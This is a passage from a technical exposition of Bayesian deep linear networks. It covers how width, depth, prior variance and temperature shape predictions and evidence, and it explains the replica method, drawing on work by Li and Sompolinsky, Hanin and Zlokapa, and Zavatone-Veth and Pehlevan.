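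The variance equals $u_0^L\sigma^2\|x_\perp\|^2/N_0$, where $x_\perp$ is the component of $x$ orthogonal to the span of the training inputs. All the sampled networks therefore give the same output for any input within the span, and $u_0$ determines how much their outputs differ for other inputs.

The renormalized kernel $u_0^LK_0$ describes the whole network's predictions. It isn't the average kernel of any hidden layer, and Li and Sompolinsky stress that learning changes different statistics of the hidden kernels in different ways. With several outputs, a small matrix replaces the scalar $u_0$.

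The mean squared readout of the top hidden layer, $r_L=\frac1Py^\top K_L^{-1}y$, does follow the simple rule. For $N>P$, its average over trained networks is $\langle r_L\rangle=r_0/u_0^L$, which gives a way to measure $u_0$ in a simulation. Li and Sompolinsky sample networks, calculate $r_L$ for each, and compare $r_0/\langle r_L\rangle$ with the theoretical $u_0^L$.

### When narrower networks have lower error

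Suppose the training set, the depth and $\sigma$ stay the same and only the hidden width changes. The squared bias depends on the mean prediction, so it stays the same too. Width therefore affects the expected test error only through the factor $u_0^L$ in the variance.

At infinite width this factor is $\sigma^{2L}$. As the network gets narrower, $\alpha$ increases and $u_0^L$ moves steadily towards $r_0$. Narrower networks therefore have lower error if

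$$\sigma^{2L}>r_0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\sigma^{2(L+1)}>\nu .$$

If the inequality is reversed, wider networks have lower error, even though they have more weights and networks of every width fit the data perfectly. If the two sides are equal, $u_0=\sigma^2$ at every width, so width doesn't affect the error.

The second form of the condition compares the squared length of the weights under the prior with the squared length needed to fit the data. Under the prior, each entry of $\theta$ has variance $\sigma^{2(L+1)}/N_0$, so the part of $\theta$ within the span of the training inputs has an average squared length of $\sigma^{2(L+1)}\alpha_0$. Fitting the data requires a squared length of $\nu\alpha_0$. When the prior average is larger than this, the labels are evidence for a smaller overall scale. The hidden layers apply that scale to all directions, so the variance also falls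 outside the span. This is a quantitative version of the adaptation that Hanin and Zlokapa describe geometrically. It is strongest in narrow networks, because an unusual scale is more probable when there are fewer units to average over. In the limit of very large load, the variance becomes $\nu\|x_\perp\|^2/N_0$, which does not depend on $\sigma$.

This result applies to the error of a typical single network sampled from the posterior. Averaging the predictions of many sampled networks removes the variance and leaves the minimum-norm interpolant, which does not depend on width. A smaller $\sigma$ also lowers the variance at every width, so someone who can choose $\sigma$ freely has less reason to change the width.

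### More examples than hidden units

Li and Sompolinsky call a network wide if $N>P$ and narrow if $N<P$. In a wide network the readout can fit the data with almost any hidden weights, but in a narrow one the hidden weights have to change as well. At zero temperature, the posterior gives zero probability to hidden weights that don't allow a perfect fit.

Narrow networks need separate treatment because their hidden kernels have no inverse, which changes the intermediate equations for $u_{L-1}$ and the layers below it. Li and Sompolinsky replace each inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it isn't zero, and they explicitly require the labels to lie within the span of the hidden responses. The final equation for $u_0$ holds at any load because it contains only $K_0$, which stays invertible as long as $\alpha_0<1$.

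As a result, the predictions change smoothly as $\alpha$ passes 1, but some properties of the hidden layers do not. The average readout $\langle r_L\rangle$ follows $r_0/u_0^L$ up to $\alpha=1$ and then falls below it by $1-1/\alpha$, so it has a kink at $\alpha=1$.

Narrow and wide networks differ most when the prior is broad. Before the saddle-point approximation, the integral for each layer contains $u^{(N-P)/2}e^{-Nu/2\sigma^2}$. If $N>P$, the power increases with $u$ and only the prior's exponential limits it, so $u_0$ grows with $\sigma$, roughly as $\sigma^2(1-\alpha)$. If $P>N$, the power decreases with $u$. For large $\sigma$, $u_0^L\approx\alpha r_0/(\alpha-1)$, which falls as $\sigma$ grows because $r_0=\nu/\sigma^2$.

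The variance is proportional to $\sigma^2u_0^L$. For one hidden layer with $\nu=1$ and $\sigma^2=10$, this product is 100 at infinite width, 51 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.96 at $\alpha=2$. As $\sigma$ increases further, the first two values grow without limit, but the third never exceeds 2. An infinite-width theory would therefore badly overestimate the error of a narrow network with a broad prior.

As the prior narrows ($\sigma \to 0$), $u_0$ approaches $(\alpha\nu)^{1/(L+1)}$ at any positive load, because fitting the labels still requires large enough weights. In the infinite-width theory, by contrast, $u_0=\sigma^2$ goes to zero.

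### Simulations with clustered inputs

Li and Sompolinsky tested the theory on data whose test inputs resemble the training inputs. The $P$ training inputs are random Gaussian vectors that act as cluster centres. Each test input is a slightly shrunken centre plus Gaussian noise, $x_{\text{test}}=\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,x^\mu+\sqrt\gamma\,\eta$, so the noise contributes a fraction $\gamma$ of its variance. The labels come from a linear teacher with weights of variance $\sigma_w^2$, plus noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. They sampled networks with Langevin dynamics at $T=0.001$, which is low enough to approximate zero temperature in most of the experiments.

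To study the effect of width, Li and Sompolinsky trained networks with one hidden layer on 300 examples with 1,000 input dimensions, using $\gamma=0.05$, $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_\epsilon=0.1$. For such data, random matrix theory gives $\nu=\sigma_w^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2/(1-\alpha_0)\approx1.01$. Narrower networks should then do better when $\sigma^4>1.01$, so the switch should occur at almost exactly $\sigma=1$. In the experiments, the error fell as the network got wider at $\sigma=0.5$ and rose at $\sigma=1.3$.

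The formulas for the mean and variance also give the size of the effect. The errors below are relative to the teacher's noise-free output, which has a mean square of about 1.

| Hidden width | Load $\alpha$ | Test error at $\sigma=0.5$ | Test error at $\sigma=1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0.047 | 0.145 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.058 | 0.088 |

The squared bias is 0.045 in every case. At $\sigma=0.5$ the variance is several times larger at width 300 than at infinite width, but still small compared with the squared bias, so the error changes little. At $\sigma=1.3$ the variance makes up most of the infinite-width error, and it is less than half as large in a narrow network.

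### The peak at one example per input dimension

Changing the number of examples is more complicated than changing the width because it affects $\alpha$, $\alpha_0$, $r_0$ and the kernels at once. Li and Sompolinsky focus on the region near $\alpha_0=1$. With a noisy teacher, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant becomes very large there, which causes the error peak that Advani and colleagues found for a single linear neuron.

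The hidden layers change the variance near the peak but cannot remove the error's divergence. As $\alpha_0$ approaches 1 from below, $r_0$ diverges as $1/(1-\alpha_0)$ and $u_0$ as $(1-\alpha_0)^{-1/(L+1)}$. The training inputs also come to span nearly the whole input space, so the part of a test input outside their span shrinks in proportion to $1-\alpha_0$. This shrinkage outweighs the growth of $u_0$, so the variance vanishes as $(1-\alpha_0)^{1/(L+1)}$. The squared bias diverges as $1/(1-\alpha_0)$ and dominates the error.

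In their simulation, the networks had 500 input dimensions and one hidden layer of 200 units, with $\gamma=0.1$, $\sigma_\epsilon=0.3$ and $\sigma=\sigma_w=1$. The large-size formulas give the following values for these settings.

| Data density $\alpha_0$ | Examples | $u_0$ | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.10 | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 450 | 1.53 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 495 | 4.29 | 0.004 | 0.97 |

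When $\alpha_0>1$ the network can't fit generic labels exactly, and only one linear map minimises the training error. Many weight settings produce this map, but they all make the same predictions, so the variance is zero. If the hidden layers are wide enough to represent the map, the network makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares, and the hidden layers have no effect on the test error.

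Li and Sompolinsky repeated the experiment with labels of $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random for each cluster and shared by all the test inputs around it. The error again diverged at $\alpha_0=1$, but it was now lowest at $\alpha_0<1$. Each additional cluster adds another arbitrary label to fit, and a linear map can't fit more of these than it has input dimensions. With the linear teacher, the error was lowest at $\alpha_0>1$, where additional examples average out the noise.

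The peak resembles double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as a model grows. Li and Sompolinsky use this term only when the number of weights changes and the training set stays fixed. By that definition, a deep linear network with one output has no double descent, because its error either only rises or only falls as the hidden layers get wider.

### Nonzero temperature

At a positive temperature the network no longer fits its training labels exactly. The derivation stays the same except that $TI$ remains next to the kernel, so the equation for $u_0$ becomes

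$$1-\frac{u_0}{\sigma^2}=\frac1N\mathrm{Tr}\bigl[G\,u_0^LK_0\bigr]-\frac1N\,y^\top G^2u_0^LK_0\,y,\qquad G=(u_0^LK_0+TI)^{-1}.$$

As $T$ goes to zero, the trace tends to $P$, the last term tends to $\alpha r_0/u_0^L$, and the earlier equation returns. The prediction now has

$$\langle f(x)\rangle=u_0^Lk_0^\top G\,y,\qquad \langle\delta f(x)^2\rangle=u_0^L\Bigl(K_0(x,x)-u_0^Lk_0^\top G\,k_0\Bigr).$$

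At positive temperature, the factor $u_0^L$ no longer cancels in the mean. Dividing through by it shows that the mean is given by regression with an L2 penalty of strength $T/u_0^L$. Along an eigenvector of $K_0$ with eigenvalue $d$, the mean prediction reproduces a fraction $d/(d+T/u_0^L)$ of the labels. If $d=T$ and $L=1$, this fraction is a half when $u_0=1$, a third when $u_0=0.5$ and two thirds when $u_0=2$. Width and depth therefore affect the bias as well as the variance, because a larger $u_0^L$ weakens the penalty.

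A temperature above zero can improve predictions because it stops the network from fitting noise along directions with tiny eigenvalues. This removes the divergence at $\alpha_0=1$. The L2 term in the cost function can't do this at zero temperature, because its strength is proportional to $T$. Li and Sompolinsky calculated the best temperature for random cluster labels with 400 input dimensions, 800 hidden units and $\sigma=0.5$. The best temperature was zero at data densities of 0.1 and 0.25, and positive at 0.75, 0.875 and 1.

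The peak also made the simulations harder to compare with the zero-temperature theory. Close to $\alpha_0=1$ the smallest eigenvalues of $K_0$ approach zero, so even $T=0.001$ is not negligible. Li and Sompolinsky therefore used the finite-temperature formulas to draw the theoretical curves for that experiment.

### Does the posterior describe gradient descent?

The theory describes networks sampled from a posterior, but almost nobody trains networks this way. The simulations use Langevin dynamics, which samples from the same posterior, so they test the calculation at finite size but not whether ordinary training leads to similar networks.

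In the simplest case, gradient flow and the zero-temperature posterior agree exactly. When a linear neuron starts from random Gaussian weights of variance $\sigma^2$ and follows gradient flow with $\alpha_0<1$, the part of its weight vector within the span of the training inputs converges to $\theta_*$. The perpendicular part, which lies in what Advani and colleagues call the frozen subspace, keeps its random initial value. The resulting weights have the same distribution as the zero-temperature posterior for $L=0$. For infinitely wide linear networks with a fixed training set, the two theories also make the same predictions, because both their kernels are multiples of the input kernel.

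For nonlinear networks, the theories of linearised gradient descent and Bayesian networks differ even at infinite width, and *Connecting NTK and NNGP* (2023) describes them as two disparate frameworks. For linear networks, the gradient-descent and Bayesian results differ only at finite load. Gradient flow preserves the balance matrix $B$, so the trained weights depend on each layer's initial strength. Langevin training runs until noise and the L2 penalty have removed any dependence on the starting weights.

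Li and Sompolinsky compared their theory with gradient descent that starts from random weights and stops early. They used the variance of the starting weights in place of $\sigma^2$. The test error increased with width when this variance was large and decreased when it was small, as the theory predicts for large and small $\sigma$. They describe the agreement as qualitative.

They also compare temperature to early stopping. In a single linear neuron that starts from zero, the two give different formulas for how much of the labels the neuron fits along each eigenvector, but in both cases it fits the directions with large eigenvalues almost completely and leaves those with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted.

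## What does the exact solution say about depth?

The renormalization factor $u_0$ comes from a calculation that fixes the depth while the width, the input dimension and the number of examples go to infinity. The calculation doesn't cover finite networks or networks whose depth also grows. An exact solution covers both cases for one output at zero temperature. It shows that depth changes only how much the predictions vary for inputs outside the span of the training data.

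### A Gaussian with a random scale

Suppose every weight is fixed except those of the first layer. Each entry of $\theta$ is then a sum of Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, so the entries are independent Gaussians with the same variance. The other layers affect nothing but that variance. Under the prior, therefore,

$$\theta=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 s}{N_0}}\;g,\qquad s=\sigma^{2L}\,q_1q_2\cdots q_L,$$

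where $g$ is a vector of $N_0$ independent standard Gaussians and each $q_l$ is the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. The readout contributes one of these averages and every hidden matrix above the first contributes another. The number $s$ multiplies the input kernel, and the saddle-point calculation replaces it with its most likely value, $u_0^L$.

Such a distribution is called a scale mixture of Gaussians. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) describe deep linear networks this way in *Depth induces scale-averaging in overparameterized linear Bayesian neural networks*. With several outputs, a random matrix replaces $s$.

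Each $q_l$ has mean 1 and variance $2/N$. At $\sigma=1$ the scale $s$ therefore has mean 1 and variance $(1+2/N)^L-1$, which grows with depth. With 100 units per layer, its standard deviation is 0.14 for one hidden layer, 0.47 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. The median of $s$ falls to about 0.37 with a hundred hidden layers, so most networks drawn from that prior have small outputs and a few have very large ones.

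In *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (2021), Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derive the resulting distribution of the output for a single input. It matches histograms of $10^8$ random samples at several depths and widths. With one hidden layer of two units, for example, the output follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. In general, the probability of an output larger than $\rho$ falls roughly as $\exp(-c\,\rho^{2/(L+1)})$ for some constant $c$. The tail is Gaussian without hidden layers, exponential with one, and heavier with more. The power $2/(L+1)$ is the same at every finite width. Approximations that start from infinite width and add corrections in powers of $1/N$ always have Gaussian tails, so they miss the heavier tails of finite networks with hidden layers.

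### What the labels reveal about the scale

At zero temperature, the labels fix the part of $\theta$ within the span of the training inputs at $\theta_*$. Under the prior, for a given $s$, that part is a Gaussian vector with $P$ components of variance $\sigma^2s/N_0$. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the scale after training:

$$p(s\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(s)\;s^{-P/2}\exp\Bigl[-\frac{P\nu}{2\sigma^2s}\Bigr].$$

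The last two factors come from the labels, and their product is largest at $s=\nu/\sigma^2$.

Given $s$, the part of $\theta$ outside the span is still Gaussian and independent of the labels. Averaging over $s$ gives the mean and variance of the prediction:

$$\langle f(x)\rangle=\theta_*^\top x,\qquad \langle\delta f(x)^2\rangle=V\,\frac{\|x_\perp\|^2}{N_0},\qquad V=\sigma^2\langle s\rangle .$$

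As Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out, every Gaussian in the mixture has the same mean at zero temperature, so the architecture affects only the variance factor $V$.

Hanin and Zlokapa solve the zero-temperature case for any number of examples $P\le N_0$, any depth and any hidden widths. Their solution also includes the model evidence, which is the probability density of the training labels averaged over the prior on the weights. Statisticians use the evidence to compare models that fit the data equally well, such as two networks that both interpolate the labels.

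The formulas contain Meijer-G functions, a large family that includes exponentials and Bessel functions. They are defined in general by an integral in the complex plane over products and ratios of gamma functions, which extend the factorial to non-integers. The ones needed here are, apart from constants, probability densities of products of independent Gamma random variables. A sum of squared Gaussians is a Gamma variable. The evidence is such a density, with one Gamma variable for each hidden layer and one for the data. The number of examples enters the function in the same way as the width of an extra layer. The variance is a ratio of two Meijer-G functions.

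With one hidden layer, the ratio reduces to modified Bessel functions $K$:

$$V=\sigma^2\sqrt{\alpha\nu}\;\frac{K_{p+1}(\omega)}{K_p(\omega)},\qquad p=\frac{N-P}{2},\qquad \omega=\frac{\sqrt{NP\nu}}{\sigma^2}.$$

This lets us check how large a network must be before the proportional limit is accurate. For $\sigma=1$, $\nu=0.25$ and $N=P$, the limit gives $V=0.5$. The exact value is 0.548 with ten examples and ten hidden units, and 0.505 with a hundred of each.

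The mixture also simplifies simulations. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan note that, with one hidden layer and at low temperature, one can sample the scale instead of the weights. For a single output, this means drawing one random number instead of $N_0N+N$ random weights.

### Recovering the saddle-point result

When $N$, $N_0$ and $P$ grow together at fixed depth, the distribution of $s$ narrows to a single value. Hanin and Zlokapa express that value through a number $z_*$, which solves

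$$\frac{\nu}{\sigma^{2(L+1)}}=\Bigl(1+\frac{z_*}{\alpha}\Bigr)(1+z_*)^L .$$

Substituting $u_0=\sigma^2(1+z_*)$ and $r_0=\nu/\sigma^2$ turns this into Li and Sompolinsky's equation, $1-u_0/\sigma^2=\alpha(1-r_0/u_0^L)$. Hanin and Zlokapa derive it from a single exact integral and take the limit only at the end.

The exact variance formula has the limit $V=\sigma^2u_0^L$, with $\|x_\perp\|^2$ divided by $N_0$, in agreement with Li and Sompolinsky. But in the limiting theorems as printed, Hanin and Zlokapa divide by $N_0-P$, which would make the variance larger by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_0)$. This factor is 2 when there are half as many examples as input dimensions. Their proof about the best prior also gives $N_0$, so we divide by $N_0$ below.

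### The best prior variance at a given depth

Apart from terms that grow only as $\log N$, the evidence at fixed depth is

$$\log Z=\log Z_{\max}+\frac P2\Bigl[\log\Bigl(1+\frac{z_*}{\alpha}\Bigr)-\frac{z_*}{\alpha}\Bigr]+\frac{NL}{2}\bigl[\log(1+z_*)-z_*\bigr],$$

where $Z_{\max}$ depends on the data but not on the width, the depth or $\sigma$. Since $\log(1+x)$ never exceeds $x$, neither bracket can be positive, and both are zero only at $z_*=0$. The evidence is therefore highest when

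$$\sigma^{2(L+1)}=\nu,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma_*^2=\nu^{1/(L+1)} .$$

This is also the condition under which Li and Sompolinsky found that width has no effect on the test error. The prior's typical scale then already explains the labels best, so $V=\nu$ at any load.

With this $\sigma$, the evidence has the same leading value at every depth and width. It favours deep networks only if $\sigma$ is fixed in advance. If $\nu$ and $\sigma$ are both above 1 or both below 1, the best depth is $\log\nu/\log\sigma^2-1$, provided this is not negative. For example, the best depth is about 12 hidden layers when $\nu=0.25$ and $\sigma^2=0.9$.

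For $\nu=0.25$, the best prior variance $\sigma_*^2$ is 0.25 without hidden layers, 0.5 with one, 0.71 with three and 0.88 with ten. As depth increases, $\sigma_*^2$ approaches 1 for any $\nu$. Hanin and Zlokapa therefore propose making the network deep and setting $\sigma=1$, which requires no knowledge of the data.

### Adding layers at a fixed load

With $\sigma=\alpha=1$ the equation for $u_0$ becomes $u_0^{L+1}=\nu$, so $V=\nu^{L/(L+1)}$. The table gives this factor for a dataset with a small signal scale and one with a large signal scale. It also gives the evidence shortfall, $(\log Z_{\max}-\log Z)/P$, which is the loss of log evidence per training example.

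| Hidden layers | $V$ for $\nu=0.25$ | Shortfall | $V$ for $\nu=4$ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.318 | 1 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 2.00 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.138 | 2.52 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.107 | 2.83 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.042 | 3.53 | 0.046 |
| infinite | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In both cases $V$ moves from its prior value of 1 to $\nu$, and the first few layers produce most of the change. In an infinitely wide network with a fixed training set, $V$ would stay at 1 at every depth.

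The result depends strongly on $\sigma$. For $u_0^L$ to stay finite as $L$ grows, $u_0$ itself has to approach 1. Putting $u_0=1$ on the left side of Li and Sompolinsky's equation and solving for $u_0^L$ gives

$$u_0^L\to\frac{\alpha\nu}{1-\sigma^2(1-\alpha)}\qquad\text{if }\sigma^2(1-\alpha)<1 .$$

If $\sigma^2(1-\alpha)>1$, then $u_0$ approaches $\sigma^2(1-\alpha)$, which is greater than 1, and the variance grows exponentially with depth.

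At $\sigma=1$, the limiting $V$ is $\nu$ at any load. Small deviations from $\sigma=1$ matter most when the load is small. With ten hidden units per example ($\alpha=0.1$), the limiting $V$ is $0.66\nu$ for $\sigma^2=0.95$ and $1.91\nu$ for $\sigma^2=1.05$, and $V$ diverges for $\sigma^2=1.12$. With at least as many examples as hidden units, $V$ doesn't diverge for any $\sigma$. The choice $\sigma=1$ doesn't depend on the data, but $\sigma$ has to be set accurately in a wide and very deep network.

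### Effective depth

How many layers does a network need before $V$ is close to $\nu$? The answer depends on how much the prior lets the scale vary and how precisely the labels determine it. At $\sigma=1$ the logarithm of $s$ is a sum of $L$ independent terms, each with variance of about $2/N$, so its prior variance is about $2L/N$. Near the peak, the labels determine the same logarithm with a variance of $2/P$. The ratio of the two variances is

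$$\Lambda=\frac{LP}{N},$$

which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth of the posterior. They explain it by counting degrees of freedom. A product of $L$ random matrices of width $N$ has only about $N/L$ singular values that are not close to zero, so $\Lambda$ compares the number of examples with the approximate rank of the product. They present this as a heuristic.

The effective depth determines $V$ when $L$ and $P$ both go to infinity but remain much smaller than $N$, with $\Lambda$ fixed. Write $q=\log s$. The prior then has a log density of about $-q^2N/(4L)$. This normal approximation is valid even for substantial changes in $s$, because each of the many layers has to change only slightly. The labels contribute $-\frac P2(q+\nu e^{-q})$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero, with $V=e^q$, gives

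$$\log V=\Lambda\Bigl(\frac{\nu}{V}-1\Bigr).$$

This is equivalent to the equation in Hanin and Zlokapa's theorem. Depth, width and the number of examples appear in it only through $\Lambda$. For $\nu=0.25$ it has the following solutions.

| Effective depth $LP/N$ | $V$ | Evidence shortfall per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

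With 100 examples and 10,000 units per layer, an effective depth of 1 requires 100 hidden layers. With 10,000 examples, one hidden layer gives the same effective depth, but the equation is only approximate because $P/N$ is no longer small. The fixed-load formula gives 0.50 for that network instead of 0.57.

Hanin and Zlokapa prove that the evidence always increases with $\Lambda$. They conclude that depth and data contribute equally to learning, but this is true only of the scale. Doubling the depth does not change the mean prediction, while doubling the number of examples also reveals more components of the true linear map.

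If the layers have different widths, $L/N$ becomes the sum of $1/N_l$ over the hidden layers, so the narrowest layers contribute most. A single layer of ten units adds as much effective depth as 100 layers of 1,000 units. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan had found a similar effect in the prior, where putting a layer of only a few units between two layers of 100 makes the output distribution more like that of a uniformly narrow network than that of a wide one.

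### Depth in proportion to width

If depth grows in proportion to width, the scale remains random under the prior in an infinitely large network. At $\sigma=1$ and $L/N\to\rho$, the logarithm of the scale becomes normal with mean $-\rho$ and variance $2\rho$. Bassetti, Ladelli and Rotondo prove in *Proportional infinite-width infinite-depth limit for deep linear neural networks* (2024) that the outputs of random linear networks in this limit follow a mixture of Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian.

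Outputs for different inputs therefore remain dependent. If a linear network's outputs followed a Gaussian process, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs would be independent. When $L=N$, these outputs share a random scale and their squares have a correlation of about 0.30, so a large output for one input makes a large output for the other more likely.

The labels of $P$ training examples, with $P$ also proportional to $N$, determine the logarithm of the scale to within about $\sqrt{2/P}$, so the prior's spread of order one hardly affects the result. Hanin and Zlokapa show that the predictions become Gaussian with $V=\nu$, whatever the values of $\rho$ and $\alpha$.

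The evidence still depends on $\rho$, because it contains the prior density of $\log s$ at the value that the labels select:

$$Z\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\rho}}\exp\Bigl[-\frac{(\log\nu+\rho)^2}{4\rho}\Bigr].$$

This is largest at $\rho=\sqrt{1+\log^2\nu}-1$. The best depth is thus a finite multiple of the width that depends on the data, and it is $0.71N$ for $\nu=0.25$ or $\nu=4$. The exact multiple matters little. Compared with the best depth, $L=0.1N$ lowers the evidence by a factor of 20, $L=2N$ by a factor of 1.5 and $L=5N$ by a factor of 4.3. These factors don't grow with the size of the network.

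A fixed depth reduces the evidence far more at $\sigma=1$. With one hidden layer, $\alpha=1$ and $\nu=0.25$, the evidence is lower by a factor of about $e^{0.193N}$, ignoring powers of $N$, or roughly $e^{19}$ at a width of 100.

### Is infinite depth optimal?

Hanin and Zlokapa write that linear networks make provably optimal predictions at infinite depth. The underlying theorem, which Helias and colleagues restate, is that an infinitely deep network with $\sigma=1$ has the same posterior as a shallow one whose $\sigma$ maximises the evidence. "Optimal" therefore refers to evidence, and higher evidence does not always mean lower test error.

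Since the mean prediction is the same at every depth, depth changes the expected error of a sampled network only through $V$, and the error increases with $V$. Depth reduces $V$ when $\nu<1$ but increases it when $\nu>1$. In the table for fixed load, going from one to ten hidden layers at $\nu=4$ reduces the evidence shortfall from 0.307 to 0.046 per example but raises the variance by three quarters.

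The evidence favors an accurate estimate of uncertainty. Suppose a linear teacher generates the labels without noise, and its weight vector points in a random direction. The component of this vector in the span of the training inputs has a fraction $\alpha_0$ of its squared length, so $\nu$ equals the full squared length. The mean prediction ignores the component outside the span, and its expected squared error for an input $x$ is $\nu\|x_\perp\|^2/N_0$. This equals the predictor variance at $V=\nu$. The spread of the sampled networks then matches the typical error of their mean, so it indicates how far to trust a prediction. A single sampled network has twice the expected squared error of the mean.

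Label noise breaks this match. It lengthens $\theta_*$ and so raises $\nu$, although the teacher hasn't changed. With a teacher of variance 1, noise of variance 0.2 and $\alpha_0=0.9$, $\nu$ is about 3, so the posterior overestimates the squared error outside the span by a factor of about three. Inside the span the posterior has no variance, although the fitted noise causes errors there too. Hanin and Zlokapa find that the error peak at $\alpha_0=1$ remains at infinite depth.

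One can also obtain this posterior without a deep network. After calculating $\nu$ from the training data, one can either set $\sigma^2=\nu^{1/(L+1)}$ in a network of any depth or use Bayesian linear regression with $\sigma^2=\nu$. A deep network with $\sigma=1$ makes the same adjustment without a separate calculation, because its prior over scales is broad enough to let the labels determine the scale.

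The preference for depth does not necessarily extend to nonlinear networks. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) finds that $LP/N$ still acts as an effective depth when the nonlinearity in each layer is weak enough, but whether a small increase in $LP/N$ raises the evidence depends on the data.

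## Does training every layer beat training only the last one?

A deep linear network with random hidden layers and a trained readout is called a random feature model. Comparing it with a fully trained network shows how much training the hidden layers contributes. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) made this comparison in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*. They found that training every layer gives a lower error when the hidden layers have more units than there are examples, but the gain is tiny in wide networks. The gain can be very large in narrow networks, although random features sometimes do better when the labels are noisy.

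### Three models and one kind of data

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues compare three models of the form $f(x)=\theta^\top x$:

- *Regression* has no hidden layers and trains $\theta$ directly.
- *Random features* have $L$ hidden layers with fixed random weights and a trained readout.
- *The trained network* has the same layers, all of them trained.

Under the prior, $\theta$ has the same average squared length $S=\sigma^{2(L+1)}$ in each model. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues hold $S$ fixed when they vary the depth. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The labels come from a linear teacher $\bar\theta$ of length 1, with added noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. The error is $\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$ for a single network sampled from the zero-temperature posterior, averaged over datasets and, for random features, over the hidden weights. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

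### The replica method

Li and Sompolinsky calculated predictions for one dataset at a time, while Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics to average over random datasets.

The method averages $\log Z$ instead of $Z$, because the average of $Z$ can be far from its typical value. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist* (Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with coin tosses. In its example, $Y$ is 2 raised to the number of heads in $n$ fair tosses. Each toss multiplies $Y$ by 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average of $Y$ is $1.5^n$. But usually about half the tosses are heads, so $Y$ is typically around $2^{n/2}\approx1.41^n$. For 100 tosses, the average is about 360 times the typical value of $2^{50}$, because rare outcomes with unusually many heads dominate it. The average of $\log Y$, however, matches the typical value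 of $\log Y$. In a large system, $\log Z$ behaves the same way, and its derivatives give the predictions.

Averages of $\log Z$ are hard to calculate, but averages of its powers are often easy. For small $m$, $Z^m\approx1+m\log Z$, and therefore

$$\langle\log Z\rangle=\lim_{m\to0}\frac1m\log\langle Z^m\rangle .$$

When $m$ is a whole number, $Z^m$ is the partition function of $m$ copies of the model, called replicas, which have separate trained weights but share the same data.

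The next step is to average over the data. On a random example, copy $a$ makes the error $(\theta_a-\bar\theta)^\top x$ minus the label noise. For given weights, the errors of the $m$ copies are jointly Gaussian with covariances $Q_{ab}+\sigma_\epsilon^2$, where

$$Q_{ab}=(\theta_a-\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_b-\bar\theta).$$

Averaging over all $P$ examples gives the factor

$$\det\Bigl[I+\tfrac1T\bigl(Q+\sigma_\epsilon^2\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\bigr)\Bigr]^{-P/2},$$

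where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of $m$ ones. This factor depends on the weights only through the overlaps $Q_{ab}$, which are the order parameters. Steinberg, Adomaitytė and colleagues (2024), in *Replica method for computational problems with randomness*, explain the same effect in magnets. The copies are independent as long as the random environment is fixed, and averaging over the environment makes them interact. Steinberg and colleagues add that the interaction is strong when a deep minimum draws all the copies to the same place.

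Integrating over weights with given overlaps produces another factor that is exponential in $N_0$. In the proportional limit, a saddle point dominates the integral over $Q$, as it did for $u_0$. To find it, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues assume replica symmetry, which means that all diagonal entries of $Q$ share one value and all off-diagonal entries share another, $q$. The diagonal value is the test error. Two copies are independent samples from the same posterior, so $q$ is the squared bias, and the diagonal value minus $q$ is the predictor variance, $v$. Bordelon and colleagues consider the assumption especially natural when the loss has a single minimum, so that all copies scatter around one point. If the posterior consisted of separate clusters, the overlap of two copies would depend on which clusters they came from.

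For regression, the limit $m\to0$ leaves two equations:

$$v=\frac{S}{1+S\alpha_0/(T+v)},\qquad q=\frac{v^2}{S^2}+\frac{\alpha_0v^2}{(T+v)^2}\,(q+\sigma_\epsilon^2).$$

At $T\to0$ and $\alpha_0<1$, the equation for $v$ gives $v=S(1-\alpha_0)$. The equation for $q$ then gives

$$q=1-\alpha_0+\frac{\alpha_0\sigma_\epsilon^2}{1-\alpha_0},$$

which is the error of the minimum-norm interpolant. It equals Advani and colleagues' error after endless training, minus the noise in the test labels.

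### Hidden weights as disorder or as variables

In the random feature model, the hidden weights are treated like the data. They don't depend on the labels, and all copies share them, so we average over them after taking the logarithm. This is called quenched disorder. In the trained network, each copy has its own hidden weights, and the integral over them is part of $Z$.

This changes only one part of the calculation, the matrix of overlaps between the copies' signals at each hidden layer. When the copies share their hidden weights, the overlaps between different copies matter. When each copy has its own independent random hidden weights, signals from different copies are uncorrelated, so only the diagonal of each matrix remains.

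### Missing proofs and independent checks

The replica method isn't rigorous. It calculates $\langle Z^m\rangle$ for whole numbers $m$, then treats $m$ as a continuous variable that goes to zero. It also takes the large-size limit before $m\to0$, reversing the order in the original problem. Replica symmetry is a further assumption. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues expect it to hold exactly for regression and random features, because the log posterior is concave in their trained weights. The log posterior isn't concave for trained networks, so the symmetry might break.

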